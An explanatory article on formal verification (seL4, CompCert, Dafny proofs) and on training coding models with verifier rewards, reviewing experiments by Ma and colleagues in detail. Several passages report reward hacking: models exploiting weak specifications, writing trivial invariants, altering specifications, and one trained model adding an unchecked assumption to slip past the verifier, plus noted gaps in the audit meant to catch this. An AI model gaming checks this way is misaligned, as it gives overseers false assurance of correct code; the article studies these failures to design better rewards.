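# Formal verification as a training signal for coding models, and AI translation of legacy code into safer and verified languages

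## What a program verifier checks, and what "safe" and "verified" mean

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires on every input it could receive. The specification is a precise written description of what the program must do. A verifier is a tool that mechanically checks whether the proof is complete. Researchers have built verifiers since the 1960s, but for decades few specialists used them, because people had to write the proofs by hand and the proofs were far longer than the programs.

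Language models have given verifiers two new uses. A verifier checks code without a human judge, so developers can use its results as a signal when training models to write programs. When a model translates old software, most of it written in C, into a newer language, a verifier can in principle determine whether the translation is correct. Both uses depend on exactly what the verifier checks, and on distinguishing "safe" from "verified", which refer to quite different guarantees.

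### Tests and proofs

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, more than any computer could try, so testers pick a sample. A failed test reveals a bug, but passing tests show only that the program works on the inputs tried. A proof represents the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and uses the program's text to derive a conclusion that holds for every possible input.

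The best-documented case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of a system with unrestricted access to the hardware) whose C code a group in Australia proved correct in 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that student projects and a port to a second processor family had turned up 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because everyday use of a young kernel doesn't test it systematically. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places someone forgot to update after a change, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

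Verified software still needs testing. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every code change. Some test parts of the kernel that the proof leaves out, such as cache handling, and some cover configurations that nobody has verified. Others check whether the specification matches what the developers meant, which a proof cannot do.

### A linear search, specified and proved

The small program below shows the parts of a verified program. It searches an array for a target value and returns the position where it finds it, or −1 if the value is absent. It adapts an example from *Getting Started with Dafny*, Koenig and Leino's introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

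```
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (found: int)
  ensures found >= 0 ==> found < a.Length && a[found] == target
  ensures found < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != target
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != target
  {
    if a[i] == target { return i; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return -1;
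}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the specification. Each is a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the method returns. The arrow means "implies". If the result is zero or more, it must be a valid position in the array, and the target must be at that position. If the result is negative, the target must not be anywhere in the array. A specification can also contain preconditions, which the caller must satisfy before the method runs. A binary search, for instance, needs a sorted array.

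The implementation is the ordinary code, which checks each position for a match, starting at 0, and stops at the end if it finds none. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations, hints that help the verifier finish the proof, and belong to neither part. Without them, the program would run exactly as before, but Dafny could not verify it.

Dafny needs the hints because its proof must cover every possible run of the loop, and the number of passes depends on an array whose length is unknown. A loop invariant solves this problem. It is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each pass, so an argument about one pass applies to all of them. Here the important invariant is that no element before position `i` equals the target, and the argument has three steps.

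- At the start `i` is 0. No elements lie before position 0, so the claim about them is true for want of anything to contradict it.
- Suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of some pass. The code compares `a[i]` with the target. If they match, the method returns at once, with a valid position that holds the target, which is what the first postcondition demands. If they differ, element `i` joins the elements known not to match, `i` goes up by one, and the invariant holds again.
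- The loop ends without a match only when `i < a.Length` is false. The other invariant keeps `i` from exceeding the length, so `i` now equals the length exactly. Put that into the main invariant and it states that no element of the whole array equals the target. The method returns −1, and the second postcondition holds.

Dafny also proves that every array access stays within bounds, and that the loop stops, since the distance between `i` and the array's length shrinks on each pass and cannot drop below zero.

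The proof guarantees only what the two `ensures` lines state. Koenig and Leino first present the search with just the first postcondition and hint that a single statement can satisfy it. That statement is "return −1", which the verifier accepts because a method that always reports failure never returns a wrong position. The second postcondition rules this out, but if the target occurs twice, the method may still return either position. A user who wanted the first occurrence could therefore have a verified program that returns the second.

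A weak specification also makes a method's callers harder to verify, because Dafny checks a caller using only the called method's specification, not its body. The guide's example is an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Dafny cannot prove that a call with input 3 returns 3, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition.

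### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) turn a program and its annotations into proof obligations, which are logical claims that must all be true for the program to count as verified. For example, one obligation is that if a loop's invariant holds and the loop body runs once, the invariant still holds. The verifier sends each obligation to a logic solver (Dafny uses Z3), which searches for a proof automatically.

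On small programs the solver often needs no help. When the Dafny team removed all annotations from 326 programs collected from GitHub, only 83 stopped verifying. When a verifier rejects a program, the specification or the code may be wrong, or both may be correct and the solver may need a hint. It can be hard to tell which. For example, Dafny rejects the team's correct nine-line integer square root program until someone adds one invariant. No general procedure finds the invariants that a proof needs, according to the Viper Project's *Loop Invariants* tutorial. That limit goes back to the 1930s, when Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists.

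With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user writes the proof step by step. The steps are commands such as "argue by induction on the length of the list", and the assistant fills in the routine detail. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains that Coq builds a complete proof object from these commands, and a small core program, the kernel, re-checks it from scratch. The features that help build the proof can therefore be large and full of bugs without harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty step.

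Automatic verifiers save labour, while proof assistants give stronger assurance and can prove statements far beyond what a solver can handle. The seL4 team has used both, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* rates the assurance from Z3 below that from Isabelle. In training, a model using a proof assistant has to produce the whole argument, whereas one using Dafny may need only the right invariant.

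### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. People who build verified systems tend to state theirs openly. Leroy describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. He says a user still has to trust the formal definitions of the C subset and of the processor's instructions, the unverified pieces (parser, assembler, linker), the tools that turned the Coq development into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq. He considers the formal definition of C the delicate part, because nothing guarantees that it agrees with the language standard or with what programmers do.

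For seL4, the list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. The list used to include the compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel against the C code and would catch a compiler bug.

Experience suggests that these lists correctly identify where defects occur. By the seL4 project's own account, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including boot code and hardware assumptions. The evidence for CompCert comes from outside the project. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, in a passage that the seL4 project quotes, reports that as of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which about six CPU-years of random testing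 had found no wrongly compiled code.

The specification is also part of the trusted base, and it can contain mistakes. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the kernel's top-level specification and 200 in the more detailed one beneath it. About half of these changes related to bugs in the design or the algorithms. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a proof can show only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. But they point out that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so a reader is more likely to spot mistakes.

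### From ordinary C to a full specification

There are several levels of guarantee between unchecked code and a proof like seL4's. Two faulty versions of the linear search help illustrate them. In one, the loop runs one element too far, and in the other, the method always returns −1.

| Kind of code | Loop runs one element too far | Method always returns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C | Reads past the array; anything may follow | Runs, gives wrong answers |
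| Rust, with the array access in an unsafe block that skips the bounds check | Same as C | Runs, gives wrong answers |
| Safe Rust | Program stops with an error | Runs, gives wrong answers |
| Code proved free of crashes | Verifier rejects it | Verifier accepts it |
| Code proved to meet the full specification | Verifier rejects it | Verifier rejects it |

In C, reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, which means the language standard places no requirement on what the program does next. It may crash, continue with garbage data, or let an attacker take control of the machine. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Rust's compiler enforces it by rejecting code that breaks strict rules on which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and when, and by adding run-time checks, such as those on array bounds.

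Those rules are cautious and reject some programs that are actually safe, which is why unsafe Rust exists. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* chapter describes it as a second language hidden inside the first, in which the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. One mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt the rest of the program, so a C program translated into Rust with heavy use of unsafe blocks may be little safer than the original. Programmers also lack complete rules for writing unsafe code. An edition of Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* from the time of version 1.63 warned that its list was incomplete because no formal model of unsafe code existed.

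Safe Rust is an improvement over C, but **memory safety does not make code verified**, because the compiler has no specification to compare the program with. *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a chapter of the official Rust reference, includes deadlocks and memory leaks. According to the chapter, logic errors in safe code may lead to wrong results, sudden stops or programs that never finish. Rust's *What unsafe does* also includes deleting the production database among the things Rust does not consider unsafe.

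Even without postconditions, Dafny proves that a method never indexes outside an array, divides by zero or follows a null pointer, and it normally proves that the method finishes. An error such as an out-of-bounds index, which would stop a safe Rust program partway through, must therefore be fixed before a Dafny program can run. Proving what the code computes requires a full functional specification, such as the two `ensures` lines together, and even a "full" specification covers only the properties its authors included. The seL4 team, for example, needed further proofs to show that the kernel keeps applications from reading each other's secrets, and those proofs do not cover leaks through timing.

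The ladder ranks the evidence about a program, regardless of the language it's written in. seL4 is written in C and is on the top rung. Translating it into safe Rust without redoing the proof would add the compiler's checks but lose nearly all the other evidence.

### Why verification stayed rare

seL4 comprises about 8,700 lines of C. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, some 9 of them for tools and libraries and 11 for work specific to this kernel. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. The true ratio is a little worse, because by the count of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the proof covers only 7,500 of those lines. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need about 6 person-years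 of proof.

Leroy reported in 2009 that the CompCert compiler consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about 3 person-years of work. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines and the correctness proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2018 it had grown to roughly 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

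Changing verified code also means updating its proof, and ordinary software changes all the time. Adding a simple system call to seL4 took a day for design and implementation and less than a week for the proof. A new mechanism for replying to messages changed under 5% of the code but broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

NICTA (2009), the research institute that hosted the seL4 project, estimated that the proof cost $6 million, compared with $87 million for one of the stricter security certifications at the usual industry rate per line. Few products need that certification, though. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway. He also makes what he calls a wild guess that only a few hundred people in the world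 can write such proofs.

Such proofs are now starting to take less human effort. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)*, a researcher who works on another verified compiler describes how Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about four days. A human guided the model but wrote none of the proof code. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. Nobody could have reported this a few years ago, but it is one expert's account of one proof, and the model had an existing proof of a similar result to copy from.

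### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning connects a verifier to a model. The model attempts a task, here by writing a program or a proof, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward. Over thousands of tasks, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. This requires no example answers to imitate, but it does require a trustworthy score. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) gets its score from the Dafny verifier, partly to limit the human effort required. It cites a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, a model that trains on the linear search with only its first postcondition can earn full reward by returning −1 every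 time.

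## How a verifier's answer becomes a training signal

Developers can use a verifier's output in four main ways during training: to filter training examples, to give a pass-or-fail reward, to give a graded reward for partly finished proofs, and to judge between a model that writes specifications and a model that tries to meet them. In each, a model first receives a specification and writes a program with proof annotations, and the verifier then checks them. The methods differ mostly in how they treat failed attempts.

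### Filtering

Filtering keeps the attempts that verify and discards the rest. One round works as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts at each specification, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. The verifier checks every attempt.
3. The developers keep the verified programs, often only one per specification, so that easy tasks do not fill the training set with near-copies.
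4. They fine-tune the model on what they kept, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write those programs when given those specifications.
5. The improved model attempts the specifications again.

Researchers call this rejection fine-tuning, or expert iteration when they repeat it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success on each of 1,000 specifications and makes ten attempts at each. About 200 of the 10,000 programs will verify, and they will cover about 183 of the specifications. After fine-tuning, the success rate should rise and the next round should cover more. In practice, some specifications are much harder than others, and those that no attempt solves add nothing to the training set, so it favours specifications the model could already solve.

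Verifiers reject some correct programs because a hint is missing. Filtering discards these programs, but it does not train the model to avoid writing them. For this reason, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues chose filtering over a reward-based method in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025).

### A pass-or-fail reward

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The simplest reward is 1 if the program verifies and 0 if it doesn't. A success on an easy task is less informative than a success on a hard one, so training algorithms subtract the reward the model would be expected to get on that task from the reward it actually got. The difference is called the attempt's advantage.

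Older algorithms train a second neural network to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, saves the memory that this network would take. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's average serves as the estimate. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

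where r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token (word or piece of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the model.

Take a group of eight in which one attempt verifies. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.33. The success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, which is +2.65 before rounding, and each failure gets −0.38. Other outcomes give these values:

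| Verified attempts out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is the main difficulty with pass-or-fail rewards for proofs, because models not trained on a verification language seldom write a complete proof. At a success rate of 2%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Groups of 64 would still fail completely 27% of the time, and each would take eight times as much compute to generate.

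A group of attempts gives no training signal if they all succeed, just as it gives none if they all fail. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems with checkable answers and report that 28% to 45% of training batches gave no signal for one of these two reasons. Accuracy and loss curves, which developers normally watch, did not reveal the problem. The share for program proofs depends on how often the model can finish one.

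*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all attempts at a task succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so the few exceptions get large advantages. A rare success on a hard task then has a large effect on training, which is usually welcome. A rare failure on an easy task has an equally large effect, but it may be a correct program whose proof the solver didn't find in time.

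False rejections do more harm under GRPO than under filtering. If an attempt contains correct code but lacks one loop invariant, GRPO gives the whole attempt a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group verifies. Because every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, the training update makes the correct code less likely along with the incomplete proof.

### Credit for partly finished proofs

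When an automatic verifier rejects a program, it usually reports which proof obligations it could not prove, of what kind, and where. A graded reward turns this report into a score, such as the share of obligations proved. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, seven after proving 40% of the obligations and one after proving 80%. A pass-or-fail reward gives no signal because all eight attempts score the same. The graded reward gives the best attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. A pass-or-fail reward would give the same advantages if only the best attempt had verified, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

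Partial credit helps when no attempt verifies, but it can make training reinforce a nearly finished proof almost as strongly as a finished one. Suppose one of eight attempts verifies and scores 1, another scores 0.9, and the other six score 0. Their advantages are +1.85, +1.61 and −0.58, respectively. Developers can correct this by adding a bonus for complete verification. A bonus of 2 changes the advantages to +2.53, +0.41 and −0.49.

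The share of obligations proved is also an unreliable measure of how close a program is to correct. If the linear search shown earlier keeps its loop but lacks the invariant that no element before position `i` equals the target, Dafny can prove everything except that the target is absent when the method returns −1. The same is true of a one-line program that always returns −1. A score based on the specification's obligations would rate the two programs equally, even though the first is one line short of a finished proof and the second is worthless.

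Trivial obligations can distort the score further. If the score counts loop invariants that the model wrote itself, the model can write the invariant "true", which is easy to prove but doesn't help prove anything else. Designers can prevent this by fixing the list of obligations before the model's first attempt, and they can also give more weight to the obligations that matter. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that with equal weights, a program with empty invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case. A graded reward therefore involves more human judgement than a pass-or-fail one, and it gives the model more ways to score points without getting closer to a proof.

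### One model proposes, another solves

Filtering and rewards both need specifications of suitable difficulty. In proposer-solver self-play, a model acting as the proposer writes new ones, the solver makes several attempts at each, and the verifier checks the attempts. The solver then trains on the results, using either filtering or a reward. Its pass rate on each specification gives the proposer a measure of that specification's difficulty.

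In Wilf and colleagues' version, a specification counts as easy if at least 80% of attempts verify, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if none do. The proposer receives a sample of labelled specifications and a request for a new one at a given level. As the solver improves, the labels change, so the requests lead to harder problems. Specifications in the middle of the range are the most useful for a solver that trains with GRPO. If the solver succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will be all successes or all failures.

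Self-play depends on the verifier more than the other methods do. If a proposer wrote ordinary programming problems, it would also have to supply tests with the expected outputs, and some of those would be wrong. The solver would train on the errors, and the next round of problems would build on them. A formal specification doesn't need expected outputs, because the verifier can check any program against it.

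However, the loop has no step that checks whether a specification is worth meeting. A specification that requires the result to be both above and below zero has no solution, so it gets the same "impossible" label as one that is merely too hard for the current solver. A specification that every program satisfies gets the same "easy" label as useful exercises. The verifier can discard malformed specifications before the solver attempts them. This saves a lot of work, because fewer than half of the distinct proposals in the experiments by Wilf and colleagues were valid.

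### Tests, learned reward models and verifiers

The main alternatives to verifiers as a source of rewards are unit tests, described earlier, and learned reward models. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on examples of better and worse answers to predict a score for a new one.

| | Unit tests | Learned reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Inputs and expected outputs | Many judged examples | A formal specification |
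| Coverage | The inputs in the tests | No fixed set of inputs; judges the program's text | Every input the specification allows |
| Accepts wrong code when | The bug affects only other inputs | The code resembles good code | The specification is too weak, or the trusted base has a flaw |
| Rejects correct code when | A test is wrong or too narrow | The code looks unusual | The proof is incomplete, or the solver runs out of time |
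| Work per check | Running the program on each test | Running a neural network once | Searching for a proof, up to a time limit |

False acceptances are the errors that matter most in training, because training reinforces them. For example, a program can pass a sorting test by returning hard-coded outputs for the three test lists, without sorting anything. Ma and colleagues argue that a learned reward model avoids the limited coverage of tests but only approximates correctness, so training against it drifts towards programs that score well without being correct. A verifier moves this risk into the specification, which people can read and correct before training begins. The verifier also needs some protection against programs containing statements that make it assume what they should prove.

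Verifiers compare less well with tests on false rejections. A good test suite accepts any program with the right outputs. A verifier also requires a proof that it can check, so a model may learn to prefer simple code that is easy to prove over faster code that isn't. That preference may be useful for verified software, but it's a drawback if the aim is to train a better general programmer.

The time limit makes the signal somewhat arbitrary. Ma and colleagues stop the verifier after 30 seconds for Dafny programs and 90 seconds for Python programs checked with Nagini, and count a timeout as a failure. A Dafny proof that takes 29 seconds on one machine could therefore fail on a slower one. A new version of the verifier can also change which programs pass, so repeating a training experiment requires the same version.

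Verification added little to training time in the largest Dafny runs by Ma and colleagues. One training step took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. Updating the model took just over half of that time, and generating the attempts took about a third. Everything else, including verification, fitted into the remainder because the verifier checked finished attempts while the model was still writing others. Shortening the verifier's time limit did not shorten the step. However, the programs were small, with a median length of 31 lines in the Dafny tasks that asked only for proof annotations. Checking larger systems could take up a much larger share of each step.

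### The argument for verifier rewards

The case for training coding models against verifiers has six premises.

1. If the verifier accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every input the specification allows.
2. The check is automatic and cheap enough to run on every attempt.
3. The model succeeds, at least partly, often enough to learn from the results.
4. Specifications exist in large numbers.
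5. The specifications say what people want.
6. Skill at writing proofs carries over to ordinary code.

The claim about acceptance is the strongest, since it is false only if the trusted base contains an error. The claim about cost is well supported for small programs. Whether a model succeeds often enough depends on the model and the tasks. Developers can improve its chances by using easier tasks, fine-tuning the model first, or using a graded reward. The other three premises are weak.

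**Specifications are scarce.** Yan and colleagues searched public sources for Dafny code and had only about 1,200 usable samples after cleaning. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that the supply of verified code is orders of magnitude smaller than the libraries of mathematical proofs used to train theorem-proving models. Specifications can also be generated. Yan and colleagues obtained another 16,300 samples by having a language model translate Python programs into Dafny and write specifications for them, and self-play could in principle supply an unlimited number. But specifications produced in these ways don't come from human judgement, which is what made them worth meeting.

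**Specifications may not capture what people want.** Writing a complete specification is hard even for experts. Tan cites a project to check an advanced mathematical result with Lean, in which a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state one key theorem formally. Preconditions can also leave gaps. If the specification for a function that averages a list requires the list to be non-empty, the proof doesn't cover what happens when a caller outside the verified code passes an empty one. Training makes weak specifications a more serious problem, as with the search that always returns −1, and some models have learned to exploit them.

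**Proof skill may not carry over to ordinary code.** Most ordinary software has no formal specification, relies on large unverified libraries, and is much bigger than the programs in these training sets. Some transfer is still plausible, because to find a loop invariant, a model has to work out what is true at each point in a program, which is also useful for avoiding bugs.

There is little direct evidence that training on proofs makes a model better at ordinary programming. Ma and colleagues trained a model to repair real issues in Python projects while also proving a small formal model of the required behaviour. After training, it resolved 72.5% of unseen issues, up from 59.6%. However, the reward also included the results of each project's own tests on the repair, so the gain could have come from the tests. In a second run, without a helper model that specialised in proofs, the repair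 rate showed no clear trend even though the proofs improved. A better experiment would train one model on proofs alone and another on tests alone, with equal computing power, and compare them on ordinary programming tasks.

Developers who want a model to write verified software don't need its proof skill to carry over to other tasks, because the proofs are part of the product. They still need enough correct specifications.

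## Training experiments with verifier rewards

Most research that pairs language models with verifiers uses the verifier to choose among a model's attempts, not to train the model. For example, Ma and colleagues describe AlphaVerus as filtering programs through a verifier in a self-improvement loop without updating the model's parameters. ATLAS, a toolkit from 2025, is one of several systems that use a verifier to certify code data at scale. The self-play method of Wilf and colleagues does train a model, fine-tuning a solver on the attempts that pass verification. The experiments below use the verifier's output as a reward.

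| | Yan and colleagues | Tan | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Specifications and annotations for existing code | Code and proof | Code and proof, or proof annotations alone |
| Model size (parameters) | 0.5 to 14 billion | 7 and 30 billion | 1.7 to 35 billion |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | 4,500 | 618, later 919 | 626 in Dafny and 391 in Nagini (code and proof) |
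| Held-out test tasks | 512 | 265, later 230 | 124 in Dafny and 109 in Nagini (code and proof) |

### How the largest experiment scores an attempt

Ma and colleagues let the model work as an agent, with up to 20 turns to run the verifier and read the errors, execute its program on an input, and submit answers. Only its best submission counts. In the task they call annotation repair, the model receives correct code and a specification and must restore the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives the specification and must write both the code and the proof.

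The main part of the score is the obligation ratio. The scoring program sorts the failures the verifier reports into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety checks (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. It counts the task's obligations in each category beforehand, so the model can't improve its score by adding easy ones. It then computes the share of obligations in each category that did not fail and takes a weighted average of these shares. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25.

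Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety checks, and an attempt fails one postcondition but passes both safety checks. Its obligation ratio is

(1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/2) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.78

A complete proof has a ratio of 1 and earns a bonus of 2. An integrity audit then checks for two kinds of cheating. It compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and subtracts 1 if anything has changed. It also searches for statements that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as an unchecked assumption, and subtracts 3 if the model has added one. A submission that fails either check also loses the bonus.

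| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 3 |
| The partial proof above | 0.78 |
| Altered specification | 0 or less |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Assumed obligation | −2 or less |

A model therefore scores higher if it submits an honest failure than if it cheats. The reward penalizes never submitting because, without that penalty, the model gave up increasingly often during the first 20 training steps, when most attempts scored near zero anyway.

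Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on the model's size. By the end of training, the 35-billion-parameter model's failures had fallen to nearly zero. In one held-out episode, the model determined that the specification was impossible to meet and added an assumption that got its submission past the verifier. Without the audit, the submission would have earned a full score.

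The search for unproved claims relies on a list of known constructs, so it can miss any that aren't on the list. The specification check may also have a gap, because the paper's account of it mentions signatures, specification clauses and type declarations, but not function bodies. In one of the paper's two descriptions of the code-generation task, the model must also write the bodies of functions. Dafny specifications often use functions. For example, a postcondition might require `sorted(a)` to be true, and a model that writes the body of `sorted` determines what the postcondition requires.

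### Hidden probes and the proof specialist

In annotation repair, the score also includes probes, hidden from the model, that test whether its annotations establish the intermediate facts in a reference proof. In the earlier linear search example, the reference proof contains the invariant that no element before position `i` equals the target. The scoring program inserts this invariant into the model's answer as an assertion and runs the verifier to check whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

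Inserting the probe as another loop invariant would spoil the test. To prove that a pass through the loop preserves an invariant, the verifier assumes that all the loop's invariants hold when the pass begins. The verifier would therefore assume the probe while trying to prove it, and a model that had written nothing useful could pass. Ma and colleagues tried this on programs with deliberately empty invariants, and the programs passed most of the probes. With isolated assertions instead, the pass rate fell to about a third of that.

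They also discard any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. This removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most Dafny repair tasks with none, so the probes matter mainly on harder tasks. No reported run omits only the probes, so their contribution is unknown.

The last component is a proof specialist, a frozen copy of the model trained only on annotation repair. During code generation, the specialist replaces the annotations in each submission with its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the better score. A model that writes correct code but can't finish the proof can therefore still earn the full reward, and a poor suggestion from the specialist doesn't lower its score.

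### Results on Dafny programs

The Dafny tasks come from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written verified programs. For the 35-billion-parameter model, Ma and colleagues compare their reward with a pass-or-fail reward and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference proofs.

| Training | Code generation: verified, of 124 | Annotation repair: verified, of 129 |
|---|---|---|
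| None | 82 (66.1%) | 87 (67.4%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66 (53.2%) | about 79 (60.9%) |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 88 (71.0%) | 97 (75.2%) |
| Graded reward | 116 (93.5%) | 99 (76.7%) |

The graded reward beats the pass-or-fail reward by 28 programs on code generation. This margin is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of test programs is unlikely to explain it. On annotation repair, the margin is two programs, which is too small to be evidence of a difference.

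It isn't clear why partial credit helps so much on one task and so little on the other. Ma and colleagues say it helps because, under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. But the untrained model did about equally well on both tasks, so such groups should have been about equally common. The runs being compared also differ in ways other than partial credit. In the pass-or-fail run, a cheating submission gets the same zero as an honest failure, and the specialist was trained on the pass-or-fail reward.

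Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. It trained the model to produce finished reference proofs in a single turn, whereas the test allowed 20 turns of trial and error. Imitating finished proofs is therefore poor preparation for working by trial and error, but supervised training might still work if it used recordings of successful repairs.

The design probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The researchers tested each model on the held-out programs every five steps and reported the best result, which favours lucky checkpoints. They did this for every trained model, so the comparison between rewards is fairer than the comparison with the untrained model. They also report only one training run per reward, and a second could come out differently.

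The 93.5% is also the combined result of two models. A separate run without the specialist reached 88.7%, or 110 programs, and the difference of six programs could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from episodes in which the environment scored both versions of a submission. Across 1,589 held-out episodes from the whole run, the specialist turned 165 failures into verified programs.

Smaller models gained less than the 35-billion-parameter model. The 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models all started at 42% to 43% on code generation and finished at 50% to 53%. They often failed because they ran out of turns before completing a proof. The 35-billion-parameter model also belongs to a newer family and trained on larger groups of attempts, so size alone may not explain its lead.

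### SWE-Proof

DafnyBench consists largely of textbook algorithms and small data structures. SWE-Proof, which Ma and several co-authors also built, starts from 500 real issues in Python projects. For each issue, it supplies a Nagini specification of the behaviour a repair must produce. The typical specification is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. The model writes a small Python program and proves that it meets the specification. This program represents the required behaviour but is not part of the project, so the proof does not directly verify the project's code.

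After training, the 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 56.3% to 100% on code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. Repair is harder here partly because it includes only the 257 issues whose reference proof needs annotations, while code generation also includes the 243 whose reference program Nagini can prove without any.

Ma and colleagues report held-out sets of 109 tasks for code generation and 58 for repair, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All three scores fit a set of 32 tasks, as 18, 1 and 22 successes. If the test used 32 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 95% would get a perfect score about one time in five. The gain from 18 to 32 successes would still be far too large to be due to chance. The 12.5 points that the researchers attribute to the specialist would amount to four tasks.

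They consider the repair run their clearest evidence that partial credit works, because almost nothing verified at the start. At a success rate of 3.1%, all eight attempts would fail in about 78% of groups if all tasks were equally hard. A pass-or-fail reward would still provide a signal in the rest, so it might also have worked, but more slowly. They report no pass-or-fail run on SWE-Proof, where the comparison would be most informative.

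### Transfer to other languages and to ordinary coding

A model trained on one benchmark may learn only patterns specific to that benchmark. To check for this, Ma and colleagues tested the trained models on verified versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. On the Dafny version, which has 131 programs, the success rate for code generation rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. On the Nagini version, which has about 90, it rose from 40.7% to 54.4%, a gain just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

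The hardest test used Verus, which checks Rust programs. Although the model had trained only on Dafny, the number of programs it wrote that passed verification rose from 16 to 34 out of 93, so some of what it learned must apply beyond Dafny's syntax. On annotation repair in Verus, it went from 8 to 11 out of 84, which could easily be chance. But after training, about 70% of its turns in Verus code generation contained no valid action, up from 51% before, and it hit the turn limit in 91% of episodes.

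Only the Python repair experiment described earlier directly tests ordinary coding. The share of issues resolved rose to a high of 72.5% across eight evaluations on 109 issues. Each evaluation has a standard error of about four points, but the upward trend across all eight is statistically clear. The run without the proof specialist showed no such trend.

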